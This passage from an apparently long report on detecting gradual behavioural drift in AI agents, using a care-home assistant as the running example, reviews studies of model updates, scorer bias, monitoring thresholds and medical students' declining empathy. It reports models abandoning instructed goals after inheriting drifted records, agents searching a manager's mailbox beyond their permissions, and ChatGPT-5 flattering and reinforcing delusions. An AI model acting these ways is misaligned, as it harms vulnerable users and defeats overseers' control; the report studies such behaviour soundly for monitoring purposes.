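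None of the seven traits is care. An operator could try to build a direction for it by contrasting instructions to notice and help people with instructions to finish the work and leave helping people to others, but neither Kaplan nor Nghiem and colleagues tested such a direction. If the agent's weights are fixed and only its notes change, the operator would also have to load the notes before taking a reading, or the reading would stay the same for two years. An operator who rents the model from a supplier usually cannot see its activations. Kaplan suggests that testing with reasoning off can then recover much of what the internal readings would show.

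## Observation of long-running and publicly used systems

People who test a public system from outside do not know when a change began or how large it is, unlike researchers who train the change into a model themselves. The supplier may update the model without announcing it, and the old version may no longer be available for comparison. Several groups have still tested such systems more than once. Their results matter to the care home because its assistant may run on a supplier's model, and its manager will also have to explain changes in scores that she did not cause.

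### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. In one test the models had to decide whether a number was prime, and in another they had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range (a number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1).

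| Test | Model | Correct in March | Correct in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 questions) | GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers (500 questions) | GPT-4 | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 48.2% |

These changes are far too large to be due to chance, but they don't establish that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. The prompt on prime numbers asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version gave it, in replies averaging 638 characters, but the June version's replies averaged four. When Chen and colleagues asked for a bare yes or no, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The accuracy gap between the two versions was thus about three-quarters smaller when neither reasoned.

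The June version also called almost every number composite. Chen and colleagues reported in their original abstract that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. A model that always answers "composite" scores zero on a set of primes, but it scores 50%, the same as guessing, on the equal mixture of primes and composites used in the revised test.

Formatting may have affected the programming test as well. Code counted as correct only if it ran directly and passed its tests, so a sound program with stray characters around it would have failed. Both models made more formatting mistakes in June.

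A care battery could mislead in the same way. Suppose the best response in all forty scenarios is to go to the resident's room. An update that made the assistant go to every room, needed or not, would raise its score without making it any better at noticing need. The battery should therefore include residents who want to be left alone. An update that shortened every reply might also lower the score for comfort even though the assistant still took the right action.

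Chen and colleagues also counted how often the two versions of a model gave different answers to the same question, much as *RADE* does with types of outcome. On happy numbers, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by less than 18 points, but 77.2% of its answers changed. Many of these changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. Average accuracy can therefore stay stable while many individual answers change.

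The study covers only two dates, so it cannot show whether a change was gradual or came from a single update. Its tasks also do not represent all of ChatGPT's behaviour. Chen and colleagues wanted to demonstrate that large changes exist on simple tasks. They mention another project, ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found that most shifts were below 5%.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

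Keeman and Keeman compared models with different names, but behaviour can also change under one name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 respond to a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, starting from 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. Each conversation lasted 20 turns. Kirgis and colleagues ran the full set twice per model, once on the public chat website and once through the API, which other software uses to access the model.

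Two research assistants and a dated snapshot of GPT-5 marked every reply for four helpful behaviours (pushing back, calming the conversation, moving to a safer topic and suggesting outside help) and four harmful ones (flattery, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and giving dangerous advice). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

The API tests took place in early October 2025. Team member Sam Paech had run the same 14 openings in mid-August for his own benchmark, SpiralBench. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, under the same API name, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour, by a roughly similar factor.

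ChatGPT-4o showed roughly the same balance on both dates, so it serves as an unplanned control, since a change in the simulated user or the scoring would probably have affected both models. Still, 14 conversations per date is a small sample, and the two runs came from separate projects, so their settings could have differed in a way that affected only ChatGPT-5. The API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, suggests that the model behind it may change. A reversal within two months looks more like an update than drift, but these data don't show what OpenAI changed.

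Behaviour also differed greatly between the website and the API. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API, and its harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the API. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way. A care home that probed its assistant through an API could therefore get stable results for a system that behaves differently from the one its residents use. The probes should pass through the same device, instructions and filters as a resident's call.

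The timing of a behaviour within a conversation can also change while its average rate stays the same. On the website, both models suggested outside help about equally often. ChatGPT-4o did so most in the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 started low and peaked near the end, when the user's ideas had usually grown more extreme.

Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats to keep one conversation from influencing the next. Their results therefore concern the supplier's changes to its product, and they note that they could not test the influence of stored memory. The scoring was also not very precise, as the two assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, but the main results held with either scorer.

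A supplier can also replace one named model with another. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured how often various models discourage self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 16.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 30.0%, the later GPT-4.1 in 20.3% and GPT-5.4 in 70.0%. These are different products rather than one system tracked over time, but a care home that accepted each new model would have seen its assistant discourage self-harm more often, then less often, then more often again.

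### Five months of scores from a deployed interviewer

The longest series of repeated scores here comes from Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 recordings of real interviews from late March to late August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Human scorers rated them on a nine-part checklist that included interruptions, delays, coherence and whether sound and picture matched. The main index is the average of the nine parts, in standard deviations.

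Zara's raw average scores hardly changed, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month, but the scorers changed over that time. Scorer A rated part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when scorer B joined and took about half of each batch. In the batches they shared, B's marks averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. A third scorer rated only 47 recordings.

Zhang and Esposito separate the agent from the scorers by treating each score as a sum:

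*y* = θ + γ + noise

Here θ is the agent's reliability in that batch and γ is the scorer's severity. When two scorers rate the same batch, θ is the same for both, so the difference between their average scores estimates the difference in their severity. When one scorer rates two batches, γ stays the same, so the difference between the two averages estimates the change in the agent's reliability. The method requires that scorers overlap in the batches they rate and that the firm assign interviews to them without regard to difficulty.

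After this adjustment and some smoothing of the batch results, the index rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. From 9 May to 10 August, for example, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the raw score rose by only 0.13 because a stricter scorer joined and lowered the average by 0.34 (figures are rounded). In a care home, replacing a strict nurse with a lenient one could similarly hide a decline.

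B was much stricter than A about delays (1.40 standard deviations) but barely stricter about the structure of the conversation (0.13), so subtracting one figure for severity is not enough. The two agreed well on events, such as whether the picture froze, and less well on questions of degree, such as whether a pause was too long. B also reported fewer critical failures than A, despite giving lower marks overall. Many judgements of care are matters of degree, so a home with two nurses as scorers should estimate how much their strictness differs on each dimension.

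The adjustment assumes that a scorer's severity stays constant. In the nine batches that both scorers rated, the gap between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, more variation than chance would explain. Zhang and Esposito therefore repeated the analysis with scorer A's marks alone. The trend was 0.124 standard deviations a month, close to the 0.102 they had found after adjusting for both scorers. Neither analysis would reveal whether both scorers had become more lenient together. To check this, the scorers would need to mark some old recordings again, as Li's method does with a fixed set of answers.

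The index also did not reflect a rise in critical failures. These increased from 2.8% of interviews to 6.3% in early May, while the index was improving, and then fell to 2.5% in August. The rise followed an update on 12 April that changed the voice model and much of the prompt. A fault in the recording system may account for part of the rise, since most critical failures were mismatches between sound and picture.

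In a separate channel where the firm tested changes before release, the scorers' overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the nine checklist scores barely moved. Almost all of these ratings came from one person, but the drop was large, and something had clearly gone wrong that the checklist didn't cover. A care home could ask its scorers for one overall judgement as well as scores on the separate dimensions.

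Support requests provided a check that did not depend on the scorers. Requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to requests about technical problems. Their absolute number did not fall, but the firm was holding many more interviews by September. Zhang and Esposito take this to agree with the scores only on the direction of change, since many people who have a bad interview never complain.

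The study measures reliability, and none of the nine parts covers whether Zara treated nervous applicants kindly. It is also a preliminary working paper. Its title page gives no affiliation for either author, but they had access to micro1's code history, job records, payroll and support data, which raises the question of how independent of the firm they were.

### How long a result stays useful

Zhang and Esposito also ask when a past result becomes too old to rely on. They suppose that the agent's reliability moves a little each week in an unpredictable direction. If *P* is the uncertainty just after a round of scoring, expressed as a variance, and *q* is the variance of one week's movement, the uncertainty after *s* weeks is

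*P* + *qs*

For Zara, the weekly movement that the firm's update records did not explain had a standard deviation of 0.086, so *q* is about 0.0074. A starting variance of about 0.003 fits their other figures. The largest change they saw around an update was 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.04 as a variance. The uncertainty reaches that size after (0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks. From then on, the firm could not tell whether a change that large had happened.

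The estimate's 95% range is wide, from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give little information about *q*. The index also moved mainly in a few steps. Once Zhang and Esposito allowed for the updates and for one jump in late May, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero. The five-week estimate therefore reflects how often Zara's index happened to jump during one spring and summer, and another agent may behave quite differently.

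The best interval between rounds depends on costs as well. Frequent rounds cost money, and infrequent ones leave the operator acting on an outdated estimate. If a round costs *c*, the interval is *h* weeks, and κ is the weekly cost of each squared unit of error, the part of the weekly cost that depends on the interval is

*c*/*h* + κ*qh*/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

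*h*\* = √(2*c* / (κ*q*))

Suppose a round of probes costs the care home $300, and its assistant's true score changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 points a week on the 0-to-10 scale, so *q* is 0.01. The manager decides that being wrong by one point for a week does $600 worth of harm, so κ is 600. The best interval is then √(600 / 6) = 10 weeks. At that interval, the rounds cost $30 a week and the outdated estimates cause another $30 of harm. If the weekly standard deviation doubled to 0.2 points, *q* would quadruple and the best interval would fall to five weeks.

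The short formula assumes that a round measures the assistant almost exactly. With a chance error of 0.2 points in each result, Zhang and Esposito's full formula gives about 9.4 weeks in this example, so the simplification matters little. It is harder to defend the assumptions that harm grows with the square of the error, so that a two-point error does four times as much harm as a one-point error, and that the operator can correct any problem a round reveals. If the home would keep the assistant unchanged whatever the result, testing has no value in their model. Zhang and Esposito don't calculate a best interval for Zara because they don't know the firm's losses or the cost of each batch.

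For slow decline, the most doubtful assumption is that care is as likely to rise as to fall. Random movements partly cancel out, so quadrupling the interval only doubles the typical error, whereas under a steady loss of care the error would quadruple. A manager who fears a steady loss should treat *h*\* as an upper limit and choose the actual interval by simulating the decline, as she would when choosing an alarm threshold.

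### Changes within a single long run

An agent can also change during one long task, with no update from its supplier. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit. News and messages from stakeholders pressed them to favour companies with low emissions instead. The measure of drift at each step was

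*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*B*₁ − *B*₂) / *B*

where *B*₁ is the money in shares that fit the instructions, *B*₂ the money in shares that don't, and *B* the whole budget. With $80 of $100 in the right shares and $20 in the wrong ones, drift is 0.2.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its original goal, and gave it the full record of GPT-4o-mini's decisions. Several models that had resisted the pressure on their own now continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal within the next ten steps. Versions that reasoned before acting generally resisted drift better, though some identified the correct goal and still failed to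 pursue it fully.

In some runs, the models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. A care-home assistant could likewise treat a new resident well but still follow an outdated note about an existing one.

A home that installs a better model but keeps two years of notes should therefore test the two together. An inherited record does not always change behaviour, as Kaplan found little effect when he placed a record of harmful advice before his probes. Menon and colleagues' evidence is limited because their takeover test used one GPT-4o-mini run, with ten variations for each new model. The effect of an inherited record was also quite different in their second simulated setting, a hospital emergency room.

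The emergency room also shows why departure from instructions is a poor measure of care. Menon and colleagues told the agents to put insured patients first and then pressed them to treat the sickest first. They counted an agent as drifting if it gave in, although most people would call that more caring.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" in a different sense, to mean an agent exceeding its permissions during a single task, such as by searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email. The researchers tested 13 models on 648 tasks that tempted them to do this. Each model's rate of overstepping had a standard deviation below 0.02 between repeated runs, so a large battery can give stable averages even when single runs vary. The study does not show whether any model oversteps more after a year of use.

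Models can become less accurate over long conversations even when nobody applies pressure. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models tasks that required them to keep track of budgets, stock and similar records for 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions stayed easy. When Şenol replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over the later turns was 65 to 71%.

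The replies gave little sign of the errors. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy collapsed, because the model consistently repeated its mistakes. Fluent, consistent notes from a care-home assistant would likewise not prove that it was still correctly tracking which residents had eaten. Şenol's tasks had exact numerical answers, so the experiment does not establish that caring behaviour declines in the same way. It also does not separate the effect of the transcript's length from that of its accumulated errors, since the summary removed both.

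*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most dramatic figures on long-running agents, with task success falling from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative loss of 42%, but these figures are simulated. Rath, an independent researcher, simulated 847 workflows with groups of agents and projected how they would decline. The paper sometimes reads as if it had observed real agents, for example when it refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months. The 81.5% reduction in drift reported for three combined remedies comes from the same simulation. The paper offers some reasonable hypotheses, such as that old context crowds out relevant information, but no evidence of how often or how fast real agents drift.

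### Moving an alarm rule to another model

Şenol also tested whether standard monitors could detect a change during a conversation. For this test, every model received the correct summary at each turn, so the general collapse did not occur, and the questions became harder or easier at planned points. Şenol developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Within 33 turns of a change, it detected 6 of 18 changing dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A second rule, based on how coherent the replies were, detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues where the difficulty had not changed.

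The monitor's design caused part of the failure. It averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes began at turn 34. A later version without this delay detected 14 of 18 changes with Llama but gave false alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged dialogues, a rate well above the 5% target. An operator that replaces the assistant's model should therefore expect to set the thresholds again, using null tests on the new model.

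A single conversation also contains too little information. If the normal success rate is *p*₀ and the reduced rate *p*₁, the minimum detectable drift for a one-sided test of *n* independent answers, again at 80% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, is

δ = [1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / √*n*

With 20 answers and a normal rate of 80%, Şenol puts this at about 24 points. Pooling six conversations lowers it to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. For the care home's 30 weekly probes and a normal rate of 90%, the formula gives about 16 points for one week and 7 for four weeks pooled. Several homes with the same assistant could pool their results to detect a shared decline sooner. But each assistant has its own memory, so averaging could hide a loss of care in one home.

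Checking the false-alarm rate takes many null tests, in which the agent is unchanged. If *n* independent null tests produce no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 78% after two tests without an alarm and 22% after twelve. To show that the rate is below 5%, the operator needs 59 such tests, each as long as the period the claim covers.

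Some researchers want to monitor ordinary conversations without any scoring. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, measure how much each message helps predict the next one. When they swapped a message for one from another turn, this measure fell by 87 to 92%, so it responds to a broken exchange. They have not tested how quickly it would detect a real change or how often it would raise a false alarm, and the measure does not indicate whether a reply was right or kind.

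### The agent or its surroundings

Zara's largest single jump, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last update to the live system. Zhang and Esposito consider several explanations. The April update may have taken time to show its full effect, or somebody may have changed a setting without recording it. The supplier may have altered the underlying model without changing its name. Or the applicants may have been different, since software jobs rose from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

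Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues used the same prompts on both dates, so a different mix of users could not have caused their results. But they could not tell whether the supplier had changed the model's weights or its hidden instructions. The difference may not matter to a user, but an operator who wants to repair a fault needs to know which one changed.

A care home that keeps a frozen copy can go further by replaying real calls. Suppose the operator stores a sample of calls from spring and another from autumn, and gives the frozen copy both. The live agent's scores come from its actual responses at the time:

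| | Spring calls | Autumn calls |
|---|---|---|
| Live agent | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Frozen copy | 7.4 | 7.1 |

The live agent's score has fallen by 0.5 points. The frozen copy has not changed, so its fall of 0.3 points suggests the autumn calls were harder, perhaps because several residents had become sicker. The other 0.2 points would be the live agent's decline, provided the frozen copy had the same facts about each resident. In a replay, the resident cannot react to what the frozen copy says, so the comparison works best for the first response to a call.

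The division also assumes that the agent did nothing to make the calls harder. If the assistant had become curt over the summer, some residents might have stopped ringing for small things and waited until they were frightened or in pain. The assistant would then have made the autumn calls harder, but the home would wrongly attribute this to the surroundings after the replay. The home could test for this by having the frozen copy answer calls from randomly chosen rooms for a few months, but the residents in those rooms would depend on an assistant that had learned nothing about them since the home approved it.

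## Long-term studies of empathy in people

Zara's scores cover five months. Researchers have tracked empathy in people for much longer, mostly in medical students, whom they can survey every year with the same questionnaire. The resulting charts resemble the one the care home wants for its assistant, but researchers disagree about what they mean. Much of the disagreement is about measurement flaws that an operator could repeat with an agent.

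### The same questionnaire five times

*The devil is in the third year* (Hojat, Vergare and colleagues, 2009) followed 456 students who entered Jefferson Medical College in 2002 and 2004. The students completed the Jefferson Scale of Physician Empathy on orientation day and again at the end of each academic year. The scale has 20 statements about doctors and patients, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Totals run from 20 to 140, and a higher total means more empathy.

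Students' empathy scores did not change significantly in the first two years. They fell at the end of the third year, when teaching shifts towards patient care, and stayed lower until graduation. The pattern was similar for men and women and across specialties.

Only 121 of the students, or 27%, identified themselves on all five questionnaires. Hojat and colleagues analysed this matched cohort separately and found much the same pattern as in the other 335. A group's average can fall without any member changing if people with high scores stop answering. That cannot explain the decline in the matched cohort, because the same people gave every score. Students who identified themselves all five times may still differ from their classmates.

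The matched cohort was too small to show exactly when the decline began. Jefferson totals usually have a standard deviation of about 12 points. If students' scores in two different years correlate at 0.5, the minimum detectable drift for 121 students is about 3 points. A loss of 2 points before the third year could easily have gone undetected.

### How large the decline is

Colliver, Conlee and colleagues (2010), in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*, re-examined 11 studies of trainees published from 2000 to 2008. They converted each total score back to an average rating per statement. Between the first and last years of training, this average fell by about 0.2 points on five-, seven- or nine-point scales. Individual studies ranged from a rise of 0.1 to a fall of 0.5. Colliver and colleagues thought changes this small were unlikely to predict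 worse care.

The conversion makes the decline look smaller but does not alter the evidence. On the Jefferson scale, 0.2 points per statement is 4 points in total, or a third of a standard deviation. A student who began in the middle of the class would end up at about the 37th percentile of the original distribution. Whether that matters depends on what a point means for patients, which cannot be determined from either form of the score.

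Their other objection was dropout. In the four studies that allowed a comparison, the response rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the first and last years. The true decline could have been larger than it appeared if the students who stopped answering were burned out, or smaller if they were the more empathic ones and saw no need to repeat their answers.

To see how much selection this second explanation requires, suppose 80 students in a class of 100 answer in the first year and 54 in the last, and nobody's empathy changes. For the average to fall by 4 points, the 26 who stopped must have scored about 12 points, or one standard deviation, higher on average than the 54 who continued. If 50 students answered at first and 24 at the end, a gap of about 8 points would be enough. Dropout could therefore quite easily explain part of such a decline, but explaining all of it would require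 strong selection.

Hojat, Shannon and colleagues later found a much smaller decline in *Does Empathy Decline in the Clinical Phase of Medical Education?* (2020). They surveyed 10,751 students of osteopathic medicine in the United States and adjusted for each student's tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Students in the two clinical years scored lower than those in the two earlier years, but the effect size was 0.13, or about 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 12, which the researchers called negligible. The decline followed a similar pattern to the one in conventional medical schools but was less pronounced.

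The survey compared different students at one date, so it cannot show that any individual changed. Response was also incomplete and varied by year. Figures in *Empathy as related to gender, age, race and ethnicity, academic background*, which describes the same sample, imply that 50% of first-year students took part, compared with 41%, 36% and 40% in the later years. A small average fall can also hide much larger losses in some students. A fall of 1.5 points could mean that every student lost 1.5, or that one in ten lost 15 and the rest lost nothing.

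Other studies disagree even on the direction of change. In *Longitudinal Trajectories of Empathy among Chinese Medical Students*, Li, Liu and colleagues draw on systematic reviews of about 60 studies from 1998 to 2019. Of these, 27 reported a decline, 20 no significant change and 13 an increase. Thirteen of the roughly 60 studies followed the same students over time, and ten of those reported a decline. This count gives a study of 50 students the same weight as one of 5,000, so it is a poor guide to the size of the change.

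The longitudinal studies also include exceptions. In *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?*, the average Jefferson score of 336 students rose from 112.76 in the second year to 115.61 in the fifth. The students also reported taking other people's perspectives more often and feeling less personal distress, which may help a doctor stay with a patient in pain. Their concern for others did not change detectably.

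The systematic review *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy* includes a Portuguese study of 77 students whose average empathy score rose slightly, though not significantly, over three rounds. The women's scores, however, fell significantly as they moved into clinical training. Brown (2017), in *Do students lose empathy in medical school?*, notes that three earlier British studies had found stable or rising scores. However, Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?*, found a drop of 1.82 points between the pre-clinical and clinical years at Leicester.

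A small average decline in self-rated empathy therefore seems common but not universal, and a large, widespread decline is unlikely. *Attitudes toward osteopathic medicine scale* describes a five-year national project that enrolled 5,669 first-year students in 2019–20 and may provide better data.

### Adjusting for something that changes with time

Li and colleagues also ran their own study at Fudan University in Shanghai. They sent students two questionnaires a year from 2019 to 2023 and analysed the 104 who answered in at least two years. Using a statistical model, they estimated that fifth-year students scored 11.57 points, or about one standard deviation, lower on the Jefferson scale than first-year students.

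But the model also adjusts for age, so the full loss of 11.57 points applies only to a student who stays in the same age group through all five years of medical school. The model assigns students aged 23 to 25 a score 12.27 points higher than those aged 19 or under. It therefore predicts a net rise of 0.7 points for a student who enters at 19 and is 23 in the fifth year, and a net fall of 5.9 for a student who is 22 in the fifth year.

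A care home could make a similar mistake by adjusting its assistant's scores for the number of notes in memory. The notes accumulate over the months, so their effect would be hard to separate from the effect of time. If the notes caused the decline, the adjustment could remove the change the manager was looking for.

Scores on the second questionnaire, which covers empathy in general and not just towards patients, stayed stable. Li and colleagues conclude that medical training reduced empathy in clinical situations but left the underlying trait intact. The general questionnaire may instead be less sensitive to change. An agent's scores on a battery about general kindness could likewise stay stable while its treatment of residents declined.

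### Questionnaire scores and the treatment of patients

These figures do not measure how the students treated anyone. Brown prints all 20 statements of the Jefferson scale, and several concern beliefs or tastes. One is that doctors find it difficult to see things from their patients' perspectives. A student who agrees loses points, even if she has learned on the ward that it is true. Another is about enjoying literature and the arts.

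Brown also cites a study by Chen, Pahilan and Orlander (2010) in which students' scores on the Jefferson questionnaire fell after the third year, while their observed behaviour became more empathic. The students had presumably had more practice talking with patients by then, so their better behaviour does not prove that they cared more. They may also have behaved well because somebody was watching, a problem that unannounced patient actors can reduce. Still, anyone who used only the questionnaire would have reported a decline and missed the improvement in how the students treated patients.

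The questionnaires do not agree closely with each other or with tests of skill. Colliver and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.41 between the Jefferson scale and another empathy questionnaire among 193 medical students, so the two shared only about 17% of their variance. Youssef, Nunes and colleagues (2014), in *An exploration of changes in cognitive and emotional empathy among medical students*, gave 669 Caribbean students two questionnaires and a test of how well they recognised emotions. Both questionnaires indicated a decline over the years of training, but the Jefferson scores correlated only weakly with the test scores.

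Even when people describe changes in their empathy in their own words, their answers depend on the circumstances. *Can empathy be preserved in medical education?* (Seeberger, Lönn and colleagues, 2020) analysed 69 essays by Swedish students, most of whom felt that their empathy had not decreased. *Ethical erosion in newly qualified doctors* (Stratta, Riding and Baker, 2016) reported interviews with nine British doctors in their first year of practice, all of whom described a decline in themselves and their colleagues. The Swedish students wrote their essays for their final examination, which gave them a reason to present themselves well. The British doctors were asked about ethical erosion, which may have brought examples to mind. They were also already working, and they blamed the decline on stress, the attitudes of senior colleagues and the priority given to physical over psychological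 needs.

It is therefore unclear whether clinicians whose scores fall go on to treat patients worse. Colliver and colleagues knew of no study that had checked the three questionnaires they reviewed against patients' own views of their carers, and suggested doing this with real patients or trained actors. The equivalent for the care home is to compare the assistant's scores on the battery with nurses' and relatives' views of how it treats actual residents.

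### Compassion fatigue and burnout

Studies of compassion fatigue look at people whose work exposes them to suffering for years. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* covers people in a resilience programme who review harmful material online. They answered the same questionnaire up to three times. Between the first and last rounds, burnout rose by 1.16 points (0.20 standard deviations) and compassion satisfaction, the pleasure of helping others, fell by 1.55 points (0.26 standard deviations). Both changes were small. Secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, did not change detectably.

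Dropout also seems to have affected the results. Among the 311 moderators who answered the first two rounds, compassion satisfaction fell by 1.23 points. Among the 131 who answered all three, the implied fall over the same interval was 0.62 points. The 180 who left must then have lost about 1.67 points, nearly three times as much. A difference of this size could still be due to chance, but it points towards the more worrying possibility in Colliver's argument, that the people who decline most drop out first.

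Researchers disagree about whether compassion fatigue is distinct from burnout. The argument that they are distinct is based on their causes. *Caring for the caregivers* defines secondary traumatic stress as stress from helping, or wanting to help, someone who is suffering. Burnout, however, can also affect an overworked office worker who never meets anyone in distress. The moderators' results fit this view, since their burnout rose without a detectable change in traumatic stress.

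The case against comes partly from how researchers measure burnout and compassion fatigue. *Caring for the caregivers* itself treats burnout as one of two aspects of compassion fatigue. In the scale used by *Compassion fatigue and stress related to cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, half of the 20 statements measure burnout, including some about an endless workload and, scored in reverse, "I am a very caring person". A nurse who no longer feels caring therefore gets a higher burnout score. *Compassion Satisfaction, Secondary Traumatic Stress, and Burnout among Nurses* (Lee, Lee and Jang, 2021) studied 219 trauma nurses in South Korea. A model that included compassion satisfaction and secondary traumatic stress explained 59.2% of the variation in burnout. The three scores overlap heavily, but a survey at one date can't show which change comes first.

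An operator can separate workload from exposure to suffering more clearly than these surveys do. It could give one duplicate of the frozen copy several hundred notes about deliveries and deadlines, and give another the same amount of material about residents in distress. If both became less attentive, the amount of work would be the more likely cause. If only the second did, exposure to suffering would matter, and reducing the assistant's paperwork would not help.

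### Practice effects and habituation to the test

A practice effect is a change in score that comes from having taken a test before. On a test with right answers, familiarity usually helps. On an attitude questionnaire, a student may remember last year's ratings and repeat them, which would hide a change. She may also stop reading closely, so by the fifth round a lower score could reflect boredom with the questionnaire rather than a loss of interest in patients.

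Researchers can measure the effect of repeated testing by delaying the first test for a random half of the group. Suppose half of a class takes the questionnaire every year and the other half first takes it at the end of the third year. If the students tested every year then average 105 and the others average 108, repeated testing has lowered scores by about 3 points. Without the delayed group, the researchers would mistake that 3-point drop for a loss of empathy.

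For an agent, deleting the fork after each round should remove the effect. An operator who suspects that old test records have leaked into the live agent's notes can make two forks, delete the records from one and compare the scores. This doesn't work if the agent has already trained on the records, because the operator can't easily remove them from the weights.

### Telling habituation from a general decline

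An agent may also habituate to the residents. *Habituation to pain* traces the definition of habituation to a list of characteristics by Thompson and Spencer, which Rankin and colleagues updated in 2009. Their definition excludes responses that weaken because the senses have dulled or the muscles have tired. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* uses such characteristics to predict how an animal working for a reward will respond. For example, its response rate should fall further within a session if the reward is available every 10 seconds than if it is available every 100. An operator can derive similar predictions for an agent.

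| Feature of habituation | Check on the agent | Result that suggests habituation |
|---|---|---|
| It is specific to the stimulus | Give a fork the familiar call bell and an unfamiliar call of equal urgency | Only the response to the bell is weaker |
| The response recovers after rest | Let a fork do several simulated weeks of other work, then ring the bell | The response partly returns |
| A strong new event restores the response (dishabituation) | Stage a fire alarm before the bell for one fork, and a routine delivery for another | The fork that heard the alarm responds better to the bell |
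| More frequent stimuli weaken the response faster | Compare rooms that ring often with rooms that rarely ring | The frequent callers get the weaker response |
| It can depend on the setting | Ring the same bell in an unfamiliar simulated building | The response returns |

Specificity is probably the most useful of these, because a general loss of care would affect unfamiliar calls too. Researchers use the same reasoning with insects. In *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, pupae contracted their abdomens less and less as a light or vibration was repeated. Dulled senses could hardly explain why one group's response increased.

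Comparing the fork with the frozen copy controls for differences in difficulty between the two calls. Suppose the frozen copy scores 7.4 on the familiar bell and 7.0 on the unfamiliar call, while the fork scores 5.9 and 6.8. The fork has lost 1.5 points on the bell and 0.2 on the unfamiliar call, so about 1.3 points of the loss are specific to the bell. The two calls must not be too alike. *Learning in Plants* lists generalisation as a feature of habituation, meaning that the response to similar stimuli also weakens. A bell with a slightly different tone might therefore get the same slow response and make the loss look general. Testing several calls, each less like the bell than the last, would show how far the habituation has spread.

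Recovery after rest is weaker evidence of habituation. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* describes reversibility as the feature that distinguishes habituation from fatigue, but a tired muscle also recovers with rest. For an agent, rest has to mean doing other work while it keeps learning, because nothing changes in a fork that is switched off. Even then, a note that calls the bell unimportant may stay in memory indefinitely. An agent that ignores the bell because of repetition can therefore fail to recover after rest.

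The test for dishabituation also needs a control, because a fire alarm might make the assistant more alert to everything. If the alarm raises the score on the unfamiliar call as much as on the bell, general alertness is the better explanation. The comparison between rooms could also mislead, because residents who ring often may have less urgent needs. Replaying identical calls under different room numbers would control for that difference.

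Setting also matters for the monthly round. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that animals can habituate to a stimulus in the place where they have met it repeatedly. If agents do the same, an assistant could ignore the bell in the real building but answer it promptly in a simulated one. The simulation should therefore reproduce the home's room numbers, routines and background messages, and some scenarios should use the calls the assistant hears most.

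### Which problems carry over to agents

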